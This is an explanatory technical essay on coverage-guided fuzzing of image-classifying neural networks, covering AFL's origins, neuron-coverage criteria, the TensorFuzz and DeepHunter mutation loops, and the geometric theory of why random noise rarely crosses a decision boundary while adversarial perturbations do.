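# Coverage-guided fuzzing of deep neural networks and its limits as a reliability test

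## How coverage-guided fuzzing was carried over from programs to neural networks

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and checking for failures. The testing tool, called a fuzzer, makes most of these inputs by slightly altering ordinary ones. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercises. It keeps the altered inputs that reach new parts of the program, discards the rest, and makes its next alterations to the ones it kept.

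In 2018 two groups adapted the method to deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The fuzzer in *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adds random noise to images. The one in *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) also blurs, brightens, shifts and rotates them. If a fuzzer finds few wrong answers, the network may be dependable, or random alterations may be a poor way of finding its faults. To tell which, we need to know what coverage guidance does for an ordinary program and how much of that also applies to a network.

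### Fuzzing a program

The neural-network tools drew most directly on American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, describe it as the de facto standard in both industry and research. The tester supplies a program and at least one example input, the seed. AFL puts the seed in a queue, then repeatedly takes an input from the queue, changes a copy of it (the mutation), and runs the program on the copy. If the program crashes or hangs, AFL saves the copy for the tester. If the copy reaches code that no earlier input reached, AFL adds it to the queue as a new seed. It discards all other copies.

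AFL's mutations are crude and don't depend on what the file means. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document that this successor project inherited from Zalewski, AFL begins by flipping bits, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. Later it stacks random changes and splices inputs together. The search is guided by the choice of which mutated inputs to keep.

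The fuzzer AFL tracks each run by inserting a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the program. These instructions count the jumps from one block of code to the next, so two runs that visit the same blocks in a different order register as different. AFL sorts the counts into eight buckets, so that a block running twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop running 48 times instead of 47 does not.

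Programs reward this kind of search because they branch. Consider two lines of code:

```
if (data[0] == 0xFF)
    decode_image(data);
```

The value 0xFF is hexadecimal for 255, the largest number that one byte can hold. If the first byte has any other value, the program skips the second line, and the test cannot reveal a fault in the decoder. A first byte of 254 brings the program no closer to running the decoder than a first byte of 3. Changing the byte from 254 to 255 makes the program run the whole decoder, which may contain thousands of instructions that no earlier test had executed.

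Zalewski showed the effect in a blog post, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and a program that reads JPEG images. When AFL changed the first byte to 0xFF, the program still rejected the file, but its execution path changed slightly, so AFL kept the copy. From that copy, AFL soon changed the second byte to 0xD8, which completed a valid JPEG header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it had produced a valid image, which was blank, grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

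Coverage feedback reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs by letting it keep partial successes. A fuzzer that draws two bytes at random hits both required values about once in 65,536 tries. If it can keep an input that gets the first byte right, it needs only about 256 tries for each byte. For a four-byte value, it needs roughly 4.3 billion tries without feedback and about a thousand with it. Fioraldi and colleagues point out that a fuzzer without feedback can't detect that it has passed a condition unless the program crashes at once. The reduction depends on the program checking the bytes one at a time. If the program compares a whole password in a single step, there is no partial success to keep, and Zalewski conceded that such a check may stop AFL altogether.

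He also measured the gain on GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to files. The starting file reached 156 blocks of code. Over a comparable number of executions, blind mutation raised that to 228 and AFL's guided search raised it to 1,765. This was one session on one program, but AFL's results in practice are consistent with it. AFL's home page lists vulnerabilities that its users found in Firefox, OpenSSL, PHP, SQLite and well over a hundred other pieces of software.

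### What a classifier computes

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function, whose output is the neuron's activation. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples.

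An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits gives an image 7.1 for "3", 5.0 for "8", and less for every other digit. If noise lowers the score for "3" to 6.7 and raises the score for "8" to 5.3, the lead shrinks from 2.1 to 1.4, but the classifier still predicts "3" because no other score has overtaken it.

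The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is a surface in that space. The boundary distance of an image is the shortest distance from its point to that surface.

A network is smooth if small changes to an image change its scores only slightly. A network with millions of weights can match every training label and still have scores that change sharply between the training examples. Regularisation covers everything in training that discourages such functions. Weight decay does this by pulling the weights towards zero. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images (shifted, cropped, brightened, sometimes noisy) under their original labels. Fuzzers make much the same alterations, so they may well be testing a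 network on changes that its developers trained it to ignore.

Developers usually judge an image classifier by randomly splitting one collection of images into a training set and a test set. This is called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation because the test images are drawn independently from the same source as the training images. An accuracy of 99% on such a test is a good estimate of accuracy on new images from that source. That accuracy is not guaranteed to hold under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from the collected ones, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs of traffic signs has to work at dusk.

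Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) also objected in *DeepXplore* that a random test set may exercise only a small part of what a network has learned. In their example, a network has learned to treat redness as a sign of a car. A photograph of a red-nosed clown could expose the fault, but a random test set will rarely contain one. Collecting and labelling more images is expensive. Fuzzing was cheaper because it makes new test images from old ones and reuses their labels.

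### Three differences from a program

When a neural network misclassifies an input, it doesn't crash but returns the wrong class in the same format, and in about the same time, as the right one. A fuzzer therefore needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, which describes the DeepHunter tool, Xie, Chen and colleagues assume that the mutation is mild enough that a person would give the altered image the same label as the seed. The tool records an error if the network classifies the seed correctly but classifies the altered copy differently. The assumption holds for a slightly dimmed photograph but fails for a handwritten 6 turned upside down, or for any digit under enough noise, and the tool then reports an error that the network did not make.

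Some oracles avoid the assumption because they don't need a label for the altered image. Odena and Goodfellow searched for inputs that produce "not a number" values, which come from faulty arithmetic and are about the closest a network comes to a crash. They also searched for inputs on which a network and a lower-precision copy of it disagree. Pei and colleagues compared several networks trained for the same task, reasoning that if one steers left and the others right, at least one is mistaken. A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, however.

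Code coverage, the signal that guides AFL, is also uninformative for neural networks. A network's software is mostly a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, and Odena and Goodfellow note that its branches depend largely on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. The network therefore runs the same instructions in the same order for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a truck. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code, which left no new code for a fuzzer to find.

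The last difference is that a network's class scores change gradually as pixels change, because sums, products and ReLUs contain no jumps. A ReLU switches between two rules at zero, but both rules give the same output there. Only the final step, picking the highest score, is abrupt. Computers round their arithmetic, which makes a real network very slightly discontinuous, and Odena and Goodfellow give this as one reason to test the running software and not just its mathematical description. For ordinary images, the effect of rounding is tiny. Changing one pixel from 254 to 255 normally changes every score by a small amount, and the network has no equivalent of the decoder that the same change unlocked in the program above.

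Because the scores vary smoothly with the pixels, a tester can also compute their gradient, whereas AFL had no gradient to use. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the image would alter a score fastest. A small change chosen using the gradient to alter the prediction is an adversarial perturbation. Pei and colleagues used gradients to steer their test inputs, but TensorFuzz and DeepHunter mutate inputs at random, as AFL does.

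### Measuring coverage inside a network

With code coverage gone, the fuzzer needs another sign that an input has done something new, and the obvious place to look is the activations. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage: the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a chosen threshold. Take a network with four neurons and three inputs that produce these activations:

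| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A covers neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Input B covers neurons 1 and 2, which raises the total to three neurons, or 75%. Input C covers the same three neurons, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would discard it. With a threshold of zero instead, A and B alone reach 100%, and coverage can no longer guide the fuzzer.

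*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) defines several of the finer criteria that followed. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data, then divides that range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all sections, across all neurons, that at least one test input has reached. If each of the four neurons in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 4, there are 16 sections. Input A reaches four of them and B reaches two more, so coverage is 37.5%. Input C, which added no coverage under the earlier criterion, reaches two new sections (one on neuron 3 and one on neuron 4) and raises coverage to 50%.

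Boundary coverage counts how many regions outside the training range the test inputs have reached. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its recorded minimum and one above its recorded maximum. None of the three inputs reaches any of them. An input that drove neuron 4 to 1.2 would cover one of the eight.

Surprise coverage measures how unusual an input is as a whole, given the training data, instead of counting individual neurons. In the distance-based version, the fuzzer takes the input's activation vector (the list of activations in one layer) and finds the nearest training example of the class that the network predicts. The surprise score is the distance from the input to that example, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. Another version estimates how densely the training examples lie around the input and takes the negative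 logarithm of that density, so inputs in sparse regions score high. In both versions, the tester divides the range of scores, up to a chosen maximum, into equal buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. Vekariya and colleagues use a simpler test when they guide a fuzzer with surprise. They keep a mutated image if its score is higher than its parent's.

The choice of criterion affects how long coverage can keep guiding the fuzzer. Xie and colleagues fuzzed seven networks for 24 hours under each of six criteria. On average, neuron coverage rose from 28.3% to 33.9%, k-multisection coverage from 28.8% to 75.8%, and boundary coverage from 0.4% to 10.8%. On one network, a ResNet-20, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches of images, after which the fuzzer added nothing new to its queue. Finer criteria take longer to compute, however. In the FuzzInsight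 experiments, a campaign of 15,000 iterations took more than two days on average with k-multisection coverage and about two and a half hours with the density version of surprise.

All of these measures rest on the assumption that the more of a network's behaviour a test set covers, the more likely it is to expose errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) draws this assumption from the 89 papers it surveys. The assumption is reasonable for programs, because a fault in a line of code cannot appear until that line runs. A neuron has no equivalent faulty line, and the survey lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

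### One pass through the loop

A fuzzing campaign starts with a queue of test images that the network classifies correctly, because a misclassified image is already a failure before the fuzzer changes it.

The fuzzer then picks a seed. TensorFuzz favours newer seeds. A seed's relative chance of selection falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each step after it joins the queue. Vekariya and colleagues describe the rule differently, as a uniform draw from the five newest seeds and one random older one, which also favours new seeds. DeepHunter favours seeds it has used less. A seed's selection probability starts at 1 and falls linearly each time the fuzzer mutates it, down to a fixed minimum. If the line is set to reach zero after 20 mutations and the minimum is 0.05, the probability is 0.5 after ten mutations and stays at 0.05 from the 19th onward. The 2018 version of DeepHunter applies this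 rule to batches of images, and the later tool applies it to single seeds.

On four image datasets, Vekariya and colleagues found that an average of 7% of the available seeds led to at least one failure with TensorFuzz's rule, compared with 65% with DeepHunter's. A campaign that begins with ten thousand images may in practice test inputs close to only a few hundred of them.

TensorFuzz then mutates the seed image by adding white noise, an independent random amount for each pixel, with a variance that the user sets. It clips the result to the normal range of pixel values. The noise accumulates as mutated images become seeds themselves. After 25 rounds, its standard deviation is about five times that of a single round, if clipping and selection do not interfere. An optional cap limits how far any pixel may drift from its original value, so that the mutated image still plausibly belongs to the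 original class.

DeepHunter uses eight transformations. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). It can move an image's pixels only once in a chain of mutations, because repeated movements tend to make the image unrecognisable. It can change pixel values repeatedly, as long as the combined changes affect either a few pixels by any amount or many pixels by a small amount each. With settings of 2% and 20%, for example, a mutation of a 28 by 28 image could change 15 pixels by any amount or all 784 by up to 50 of the 255 brightness levels. After a rotation, DeepHunter measures these changes against the rotated seed, because nearly every pixel would count as altered if compared with the original. FuzzInsight drops these limits because fog, rain and motion blur change the whole image by more than the limits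 allow.

The network now processes the mutated images in a forward pass, usually many at once, because graphics processors handle a batch almost as quickly as a single image. The fuzzer then reads the class scores and whichever activations its coverage measure needs.

DeepHunter records coverage in an array of zeros and ones, with one cell per neuron for neuron coverage and k cells per neuron for k-multisection coverage. An image adds coverage if it turns a zero into a one. Instead of using cells, TensorFuzz stores the activation vectors of earlier inputs and uses a fast approximate search to find the one nearest to the new input's vector. If the distance between the two exceeds a chosen length L, the input counts as new. Odena and Goodfellow chose this method because they judged that neuron coverage fills up too easily, and that comparing complete activation vectors exactly would make nearly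 every input look new. In the four-neuron example, the nearest neighbour of input C is B, at a distance of about 0.66, so TensorFuzz would keep C if L were 0.5 and discard it if L were 1. They found that tracking only the class scores or the layer just before them is often enough.

Each pass ends by checking the mutated image with the oracle and deciding whether to put it in the queue. DeepHunter applies the oracle first. If the image changes the prediction, DeepHunter records it as a failed test and doesn't mutate it further. It queues a passing image only if the image added coverage. TensorFuzz makes the two checks independently, so an image can be both recorded as a failure and queued, and mutating it can then produce more failures of the same kind. Both tools repeat the loop until they reach a limit on time or iterations.

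Fuzzing a neural network can produce many failing images, and counting the distinct failures among them is harder than counting distinct crashes in a program. AFL counts a crash as new only if the program's path includes a jump absent from all earlier crashes, or lacks one that they all shared. Misclassified images can't be separated this way because every input takes the same path through the network, so ten thousand of them may come from many separate weaknesses or from a single one.

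## Theory: why random noise seldom reaches a decision boundary

White noise changes a classifier's prediction only if it moves the image across the decision boundary. The probability of this has an exact formula for a linear classifier, and the same formula is a fair approximation for many trained networks. The formula shows how an image can lie very close to a boundary and still keep its predicted class through thousands of noisy mutations.

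### A linear classifier with two classes

Take a classifier with two classes whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. The difference between the two scores, the score gap, is then also a weighted sum:

g(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the image, written as a list of d numbers, w is a list of d weights, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The classifier predicts one class where g is positive and the other where g is negative. The decision boundary, where g is zero, is a flat surface at right angles to w.

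Moving the image directly against w lowers g fastest. A move of length t in that direction lowers g by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The boundary distance is therefore r = g(x)/‖w‖.

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. This changes g by a weighted sum of Gaussian values, which is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The prediction flips if the change takes g below zero, so

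flip probability = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

The number of pixels, d, affects the length of the noise, although it does not appear in this formula. The squared length is a sum of d squared values that average σ² each, so the length is about σ√d. The component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ. When d is large, almost all of the length is therefore parallel to the boundary, and movement in that direction leaves g unchanged.

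Consider a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so that d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Let the pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let the boundary distance be 0.25. If all the weights have the same size, an attacker can cover that distance by changing every value by about one brightness level out of 255. Random noise does much worse:

| σ | σ in brightness levels | Length of the noise | Length divided by r | Flip probability | Average tries per flip |
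|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 2.8 | 11 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 million |
| 0.10 | 26 | 5.5 | 22 | 0.6% | 160 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 13.9 | 55 | 16% | 6 |

These figures ignore the clipping of pixel values to the valid range. At σ = 0.05, a tester who made 15,000 noisy copies of this image would have a 0.4% chance of seeing even one flip. Doubling σ makes a flip in any single copy about 20,000 times more likely. A low flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the noise level.

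### From a linear classifier to a network

A ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as no neuron switches between its two rules, every score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Many neurons switch when noise moves the image further, but the score gap may still be close to linear. The gradient of the gap, ∇g, then takes the place of w:

flip probability ≈ Φ(−g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖))

In this approximation, the boundary distance is the gap divided by the norm of its gradient. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use the exact version for linear classifiers in their proofs. With more than two classes, the boundary distance is the smallest of the distances to the rival classes. The total flip probability is at least the probability of flipping to the most likely rival and at most the sum of the probabilities for all rivals.

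A smaller gradient doesn't increase the distance to the decision boundary if the gap between scores shrinks in proportion. The digit classifier described earlier scored an image 7.1 for "3" and 5.0 for "8", a gap of 2.1. If the gradient of that gap has norm 8.4, the boundary distance is about 2.1/8.4 = 0.25. If training had halved every score, the gap would be 1.05 and the gradient norm 4.2. The distance would still be about 0.25, so noise would flip the prediction exactly as often.

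If the gradient norm halves and the gap stays at 2.1, the boundary distance doubles to 0.5. At σ = 0.1, the flip probability falls from 0.6% to 3 in 10 million. Weight decay, noise augmentation and other training methods can change the gap, the gradient or both, and their effect on flips depends on the ratio of the gap to the gradient norm.

### The guarantee from a Lipschitz constant

Researchers often express smoothness as a Lipschitz constant. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

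|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

Moving the image a distance t in any direction then changes the gap by at most Kt, so no perturbation shorter than g(x)/K can change the prediction. This guarantee covers adversarial as well as random perturbations and holds whatever the shape of the boundary.

This guarantee is far too conservative for random noise. In the digit example, K is at least 8.4, because the gradient has that norm at one image. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations up to a length of 0.25 at most, and usually much less. A common upper bound on K is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. This product tends to be much too large, because few inputs, if any, make every layer stretch by its maximum at once. If it were 84, the guarantee would cover perturbations up to a length of 0.025. Noise with σ = 0.05 on a 28 by 28 image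 has a length of about 1.4, so the guarantee does not apply to it, even though the linear formula gives a flip probability of 3 in 10 million.

A Lipschitz constant K also bounds the probability that noise flips the decision. The Gaussian concentration inequality, a standard result, gives a probability of at most exp(−t²/(2K²σ²)) that noise takes the gap more than t below its average under noise. This bound holds in any dimension and doesn't require a flat boundary. If the average gap under noise is 2.1, K is 8.4 and σ is 0.05, the flip probability is at most about 4 in a million. With K = 84, the bound rises to 88%, which is too weak to be useful to a tester.

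### How flat the boundary must be

The flip formula assumes that the boundary stays flat over the distance that the noise travels, which may be many times r. If the boundary were instead a sphere of radius 0.25 centred on the colour image, noise with σ = 0.05 would almost always land outside it, because the noise has a length of about 2.8. The flip probability would rise from 3 in 10 million to nearly 1, with the same boundary distance and the same noise. Conversely, if the wrong class fills only a small pocket behind the nearest boundary point, noise hits it less often than the formula predicts.

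Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard worked out how much curvature is tolerable. They pick a random direction and measure how far the image must move along it, forwards or backwards, before the prediction changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, that distance is r, the length of the shortest path to the boundary, divided by the cosine of the angle between that path and the random line. In d dimensions the cosine is typically around 1/√d, so the distance is around r√d, or about 14 for the colour image.

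The bounds for a single random direction are loose because the direction may run almost parallel to the boundary. For two classes, the distance to the boundary along that direction is between 0.3 and 33 times r√d with at least 70% probability. The constants in these bounds do not depend on d, so the √d factor remains as images grow.

To measure how curved a boundary is, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball that touches it at each point without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary between two classes. Under their theorem, the √d factor still holds, with slightly looser constants, if κr is at most 0.2/(cd), where c is a constant that is at least 1.

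For the colour image, this condition requires balls with a radius of at least 15,000 times the boundary distance, or about 3,800, while the whole space of valid images measures only 55 from corner to corner. The theorem therefore covers only boundaries that are almost perfectly flat. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more curved boundary may still show the √d factor. It also applies to the boundary between one pair of classes at a time, so it allows sharp corners where three classes meet.

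The same theorem covers noise that is partly random and partly chosen. If an attacker can use any combination of m random directions, the shortest successful perbation has length about r√(d/m). This equals the length for purely random noise when m = 1 and the boundary distance r when m = d. When m is 1% of d, the length is ten times the boundary distance. For the colour image, that is 2.5, compared with 14 for purely random noise.

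Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", randomly shifted and scaled. They found an imperceptible combination that made a network label an image "pineapple". A network is much more vulnerable to an attacker who can search a small random set of directions than to a perturbation chosen entirely at random.

They tested the √(d/m) factor on four networks. Two were versions of LeNet, a small network, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes). The other two were larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each network, they measured the shortest successful perturbation on 1,000 samples and divided it by r√(d/m), so perfect agreement would give 1. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every m tested, from d/4 down to d/100.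 The ratio varied more between images as m fell, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 on MNIST.

These measurements are good evidence for the factor, but they don't come close to testing a single random direction. Even 1% of an ImageNet network's input dimensions is about 1,500 directions. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, and the boundaries looked nearly straight except near the corners. A slice can miss bends in other directions, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure the curvature in their theorem.

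### Other kinds of noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) relax the flatness condition and test random noise directly in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They require only that the boundary lie between two parallel planes within a limited radius of the image. The boundary may be jagged between those planes, as a ReLU network's is. They then look for the smallest noise scale at which the prediction changes with a chosen probability, such as 1.5%.

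That scale is again about √d times the boundary distance for typical weights, whether the noise is Gaussian or uniform on each pixel. The factor is somewhat larger for sparse noise, which falls mainly on a few pixels. The noise and the boundary distance are measured in the same way, for example by the largest change to any pixel when the noise is uniform.

The √d factor applies only if the weights do not line up with the noise. If a classifier uses only one pixel, noise on the other 3,071 has no effect, and the √d factor disappears for uniform noise. For Gaussian noise with correlated pixels, the factor is ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled to a total variance of 1. This factor is √d for independent noise and can fall to nearly 1 for noise that varies mainly along w.

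*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives the example of telling images of vertical stripes from images of horizontal ones. Every pixel is slightly brightened in the vertical images and slightly darkened in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can therefore label every test image correctly from brightness alone, without using the stripes' direction.

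Suppose each image has 3,072 pixels, the stripes all cover the same number of pixels, and the brightness bias is 0.01. The boundary distance is then 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 is ten times the bias on each pixel, but it averages out over the image and flips the prediction for fewer than one noisy copy in 10 million. Darkening a vertical image by three brightness levels flips the prediction every time. A fuzzer would therefore almost certainly miss this fault by adding noise but find it quickly by changing brightness.

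Franceschi and colleagues tested their estimate on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet images. The estimate has one free constant, which they had fitted to a linear classifier of digits. With that value, the estimate closely matched the network's tolerance for every type of uniform noise they tried. They also applied it to quantisation, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels and acts much like uniform noise. Across 8,000 images, the estimate was close to the number of levels the network needed, and most images kept their label with only eight levels (3 bits).

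The fit was worse when the noise fell only on nearly white pixels. Across 30,000 images, the network sometimes tolerated more noise than the theory's upper bound, mainly when much of the image was white. Franceschi and colleagues suspect that white pixels are systematically related to the boundary because they are common in backgrounds, and that this breaks the assumption of typical weights.

### Networks that attacks fool and sampling does not

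Many networks fail under small attacks but pass tests with much larger random perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, call this the paradox of apparent stability. Their simplest theorem concerns an image at distance r from a flat boundary and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around it, with R at least as large as r. The probability of a flip is at most

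½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For the colour image with R = 2.8, the bound is about 2 in a million. It falls exponentially as the dimension grows, so they conclude that finding such instabilities by sampling takes exponentially many samples.

That conclusion depends on keeping R fixed. If the noise has a fixed σ on each pixel, the noise vector gets longer as the image gains pixels. If R grows as σ√d, the bound levels off at ½exp(−r²/(2σ²)) instead of falling to zero. Sutton and colleagues warn that perturbations of a fixed size per pixel behave differently.

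Their experiments used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They split each dataset into pairs of classes and trained a separate network on each pair. For every correctly classified image, they computed one gradient direction and moved the image along it in small steps until the prediction changed. If this attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's length. They also tested two ready-trained ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG-19. The table gives the results on test images, with medians over a set of class pairs for the first three datasets:

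| Dataset | Input dimension | Images that the attack flipped | Flipped by any of 2,000 random perturbations, radius 2× attack | Radius 5× | Radius 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not computed | not computed | 2.5% |
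| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not computed | not computed | 1.4% |

The last three columns give the share of the images flipped by the attack that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations also flipped, not the share of perturbations that succeeded. Among the images counted at ten times the attack's length, 4.15% of the perturbations flipped a picture of a cat and 0.2% flipped a picture of an aeroplane.

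Random perturbations ten times as long as the attack changed the prediction more often than the formula for a flat boundary suggests. If the boundary were flat and the attack on a CIFAR-10 image had found the true distance to it, each random perturbation would have had about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of crossing it, and 2,000 tries would almost never have succeeded. They succeeded for 40.6% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the boundaries were flat, the flip rates would imply a true distance of 31% of the attack's length for the cat and 52% for the aeroplane. Boundaries that bend towards the image would also make random perturbations succeed more often, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

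Sutton and colleagues also built a case in which the paradox disappears. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball and meet at a flat decision boundary, with no margin between them. In high dimensions, almost all of the ball's volume lies close to the boundary, so the typical distance to it shrinks as the dimension grows. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the flip probability never falls to zero. It does fall to zero if the two halves are a fixed distance apart.

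### Dimension and regularisation

The √d factor comes from geometry, not from how well a network is trained, so an unregularised network with flat boundaries would also show it. The factor explains why a noise vector can be much longer than the distance to the boundary without changing the prediction.

The probability that noise flips a prediction depends only on r/σ, where r is the image's distance from the boundary and σ is the noise level per pixel. The number of dimensions matters only if it changes this ratio. Suppose r is 0.25. Noise with a fixed total length of 2.8 flips the prediction 44% of the time in three dimensions but only 3 times in 10 million in 3,072 dimensions, because σ shrinks as the same length is spread over more dimensions. Fuzzers normally fix σ instead. With σ fixed at 0.05, the flip probability is 3 in 10 million in both cases.

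Regularisation makes noise less likely to flip a prediction by increasing the distance to the decision boundary. If a poorly regularised network had a boundary distance of 0.05 for the same colour image, noise with σ = 0.05 would flip its prediction 16% of the time. With a regularised network and a boundary distance of 0.25, the same noise would flip the prediction about 3 times in 10 million. Regularisation may also make boundaries flatter, but the flip formula cannot show this because it assumes a flat boundary.

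Boundary distances also differ between images, and the average flip rate depends heavily on the images closest to a boundary. Suppose 99% of test images have a boundary distance of 0.5 and 1% have a distance of 0.05. At σ = 0.1, the average flip rate is 0.3%, and practically every flip comes from the 1%. A fuzzer that rarely picks those images as seeds will find almost no flips.

### What flips under noise imply about the boundary

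Read backwards, the formula estimates the boundary distance from the flip rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write it as

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In their example, a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs makes errors on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. It must then have an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image, although the noisy copies lie about 5.5 away.

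To test whether networks behave this way, they took CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and found, for each test image, the noise level that gave a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with repeated gradient steps. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of about 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. When they allowed any wrong class, they found an error at only 0.024, so the flip rate towards one class does not predict the distance to the nearest boundary.

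For any classifier and any shape of error region, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far most noisy copies of an input can be from an error. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ produces errors on a share μ of the copies, where μ is below one half. Then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23.

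The inequality concerns the noisy copies, so the claim about the original image still needs a roughly flat boundary. A classifier that is right everywhere within 5.7 of the colour image and wrong everywhere beyond would also misclassify about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, because the length of the noise varies slightly around 5.5. But its nearest error to the original image would be 5.7 away, instead of the 0.23 that a flat boundary would give.

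Ford and colleagues found one real network that does not fit the flat-boundary model, an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial perturbations. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but under noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. They cite earlier evidence that it thresholds pixel values, which removes small changes to dark or bright pixels. For such a network, accuracy under noise is a poor guide to an input's distance from the decision boundary.

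If the decision boundary is flat, a test that finds no flips also gives a lower bound on the distance to it. Suppose a tester makes 15,000 independent noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 and none of them flips. With 95% confidence, the flip probability is below 1 in 5,000, so the boundary is at least 0.35 away. That distance is about 6% of the length of the noise added to each copy. The tester would need more than 10²³ copies to show in the same way that the boundary is at least 1.0 away.

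### What repeated mutation adds

All of these calculations treat a noisy image as a single step from the original, but a fuzzer's noise accumulates over successive mutations. The variances of independent steps add up, so after n steps with standard deviation σ, the total noise has standard deviation σ√n. Its length grows by the same factor. For a flat boundary,

flip probability after n steps = Φ(−r/(σ√n))

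For the colour image and steps of σ = 0.05, the probability that the predicted label has flipped is 3 in 10 million after one step, 0.6% after four, 16% after 25 and 31% after 100. Because the fuzzer checks the image after every step, the chance of at least one flip in the first 25 steps is higher than 16%, but no more than 32%. After 25 steps the noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, which weakens the oracle's assumption that a person would still give the image its original label.

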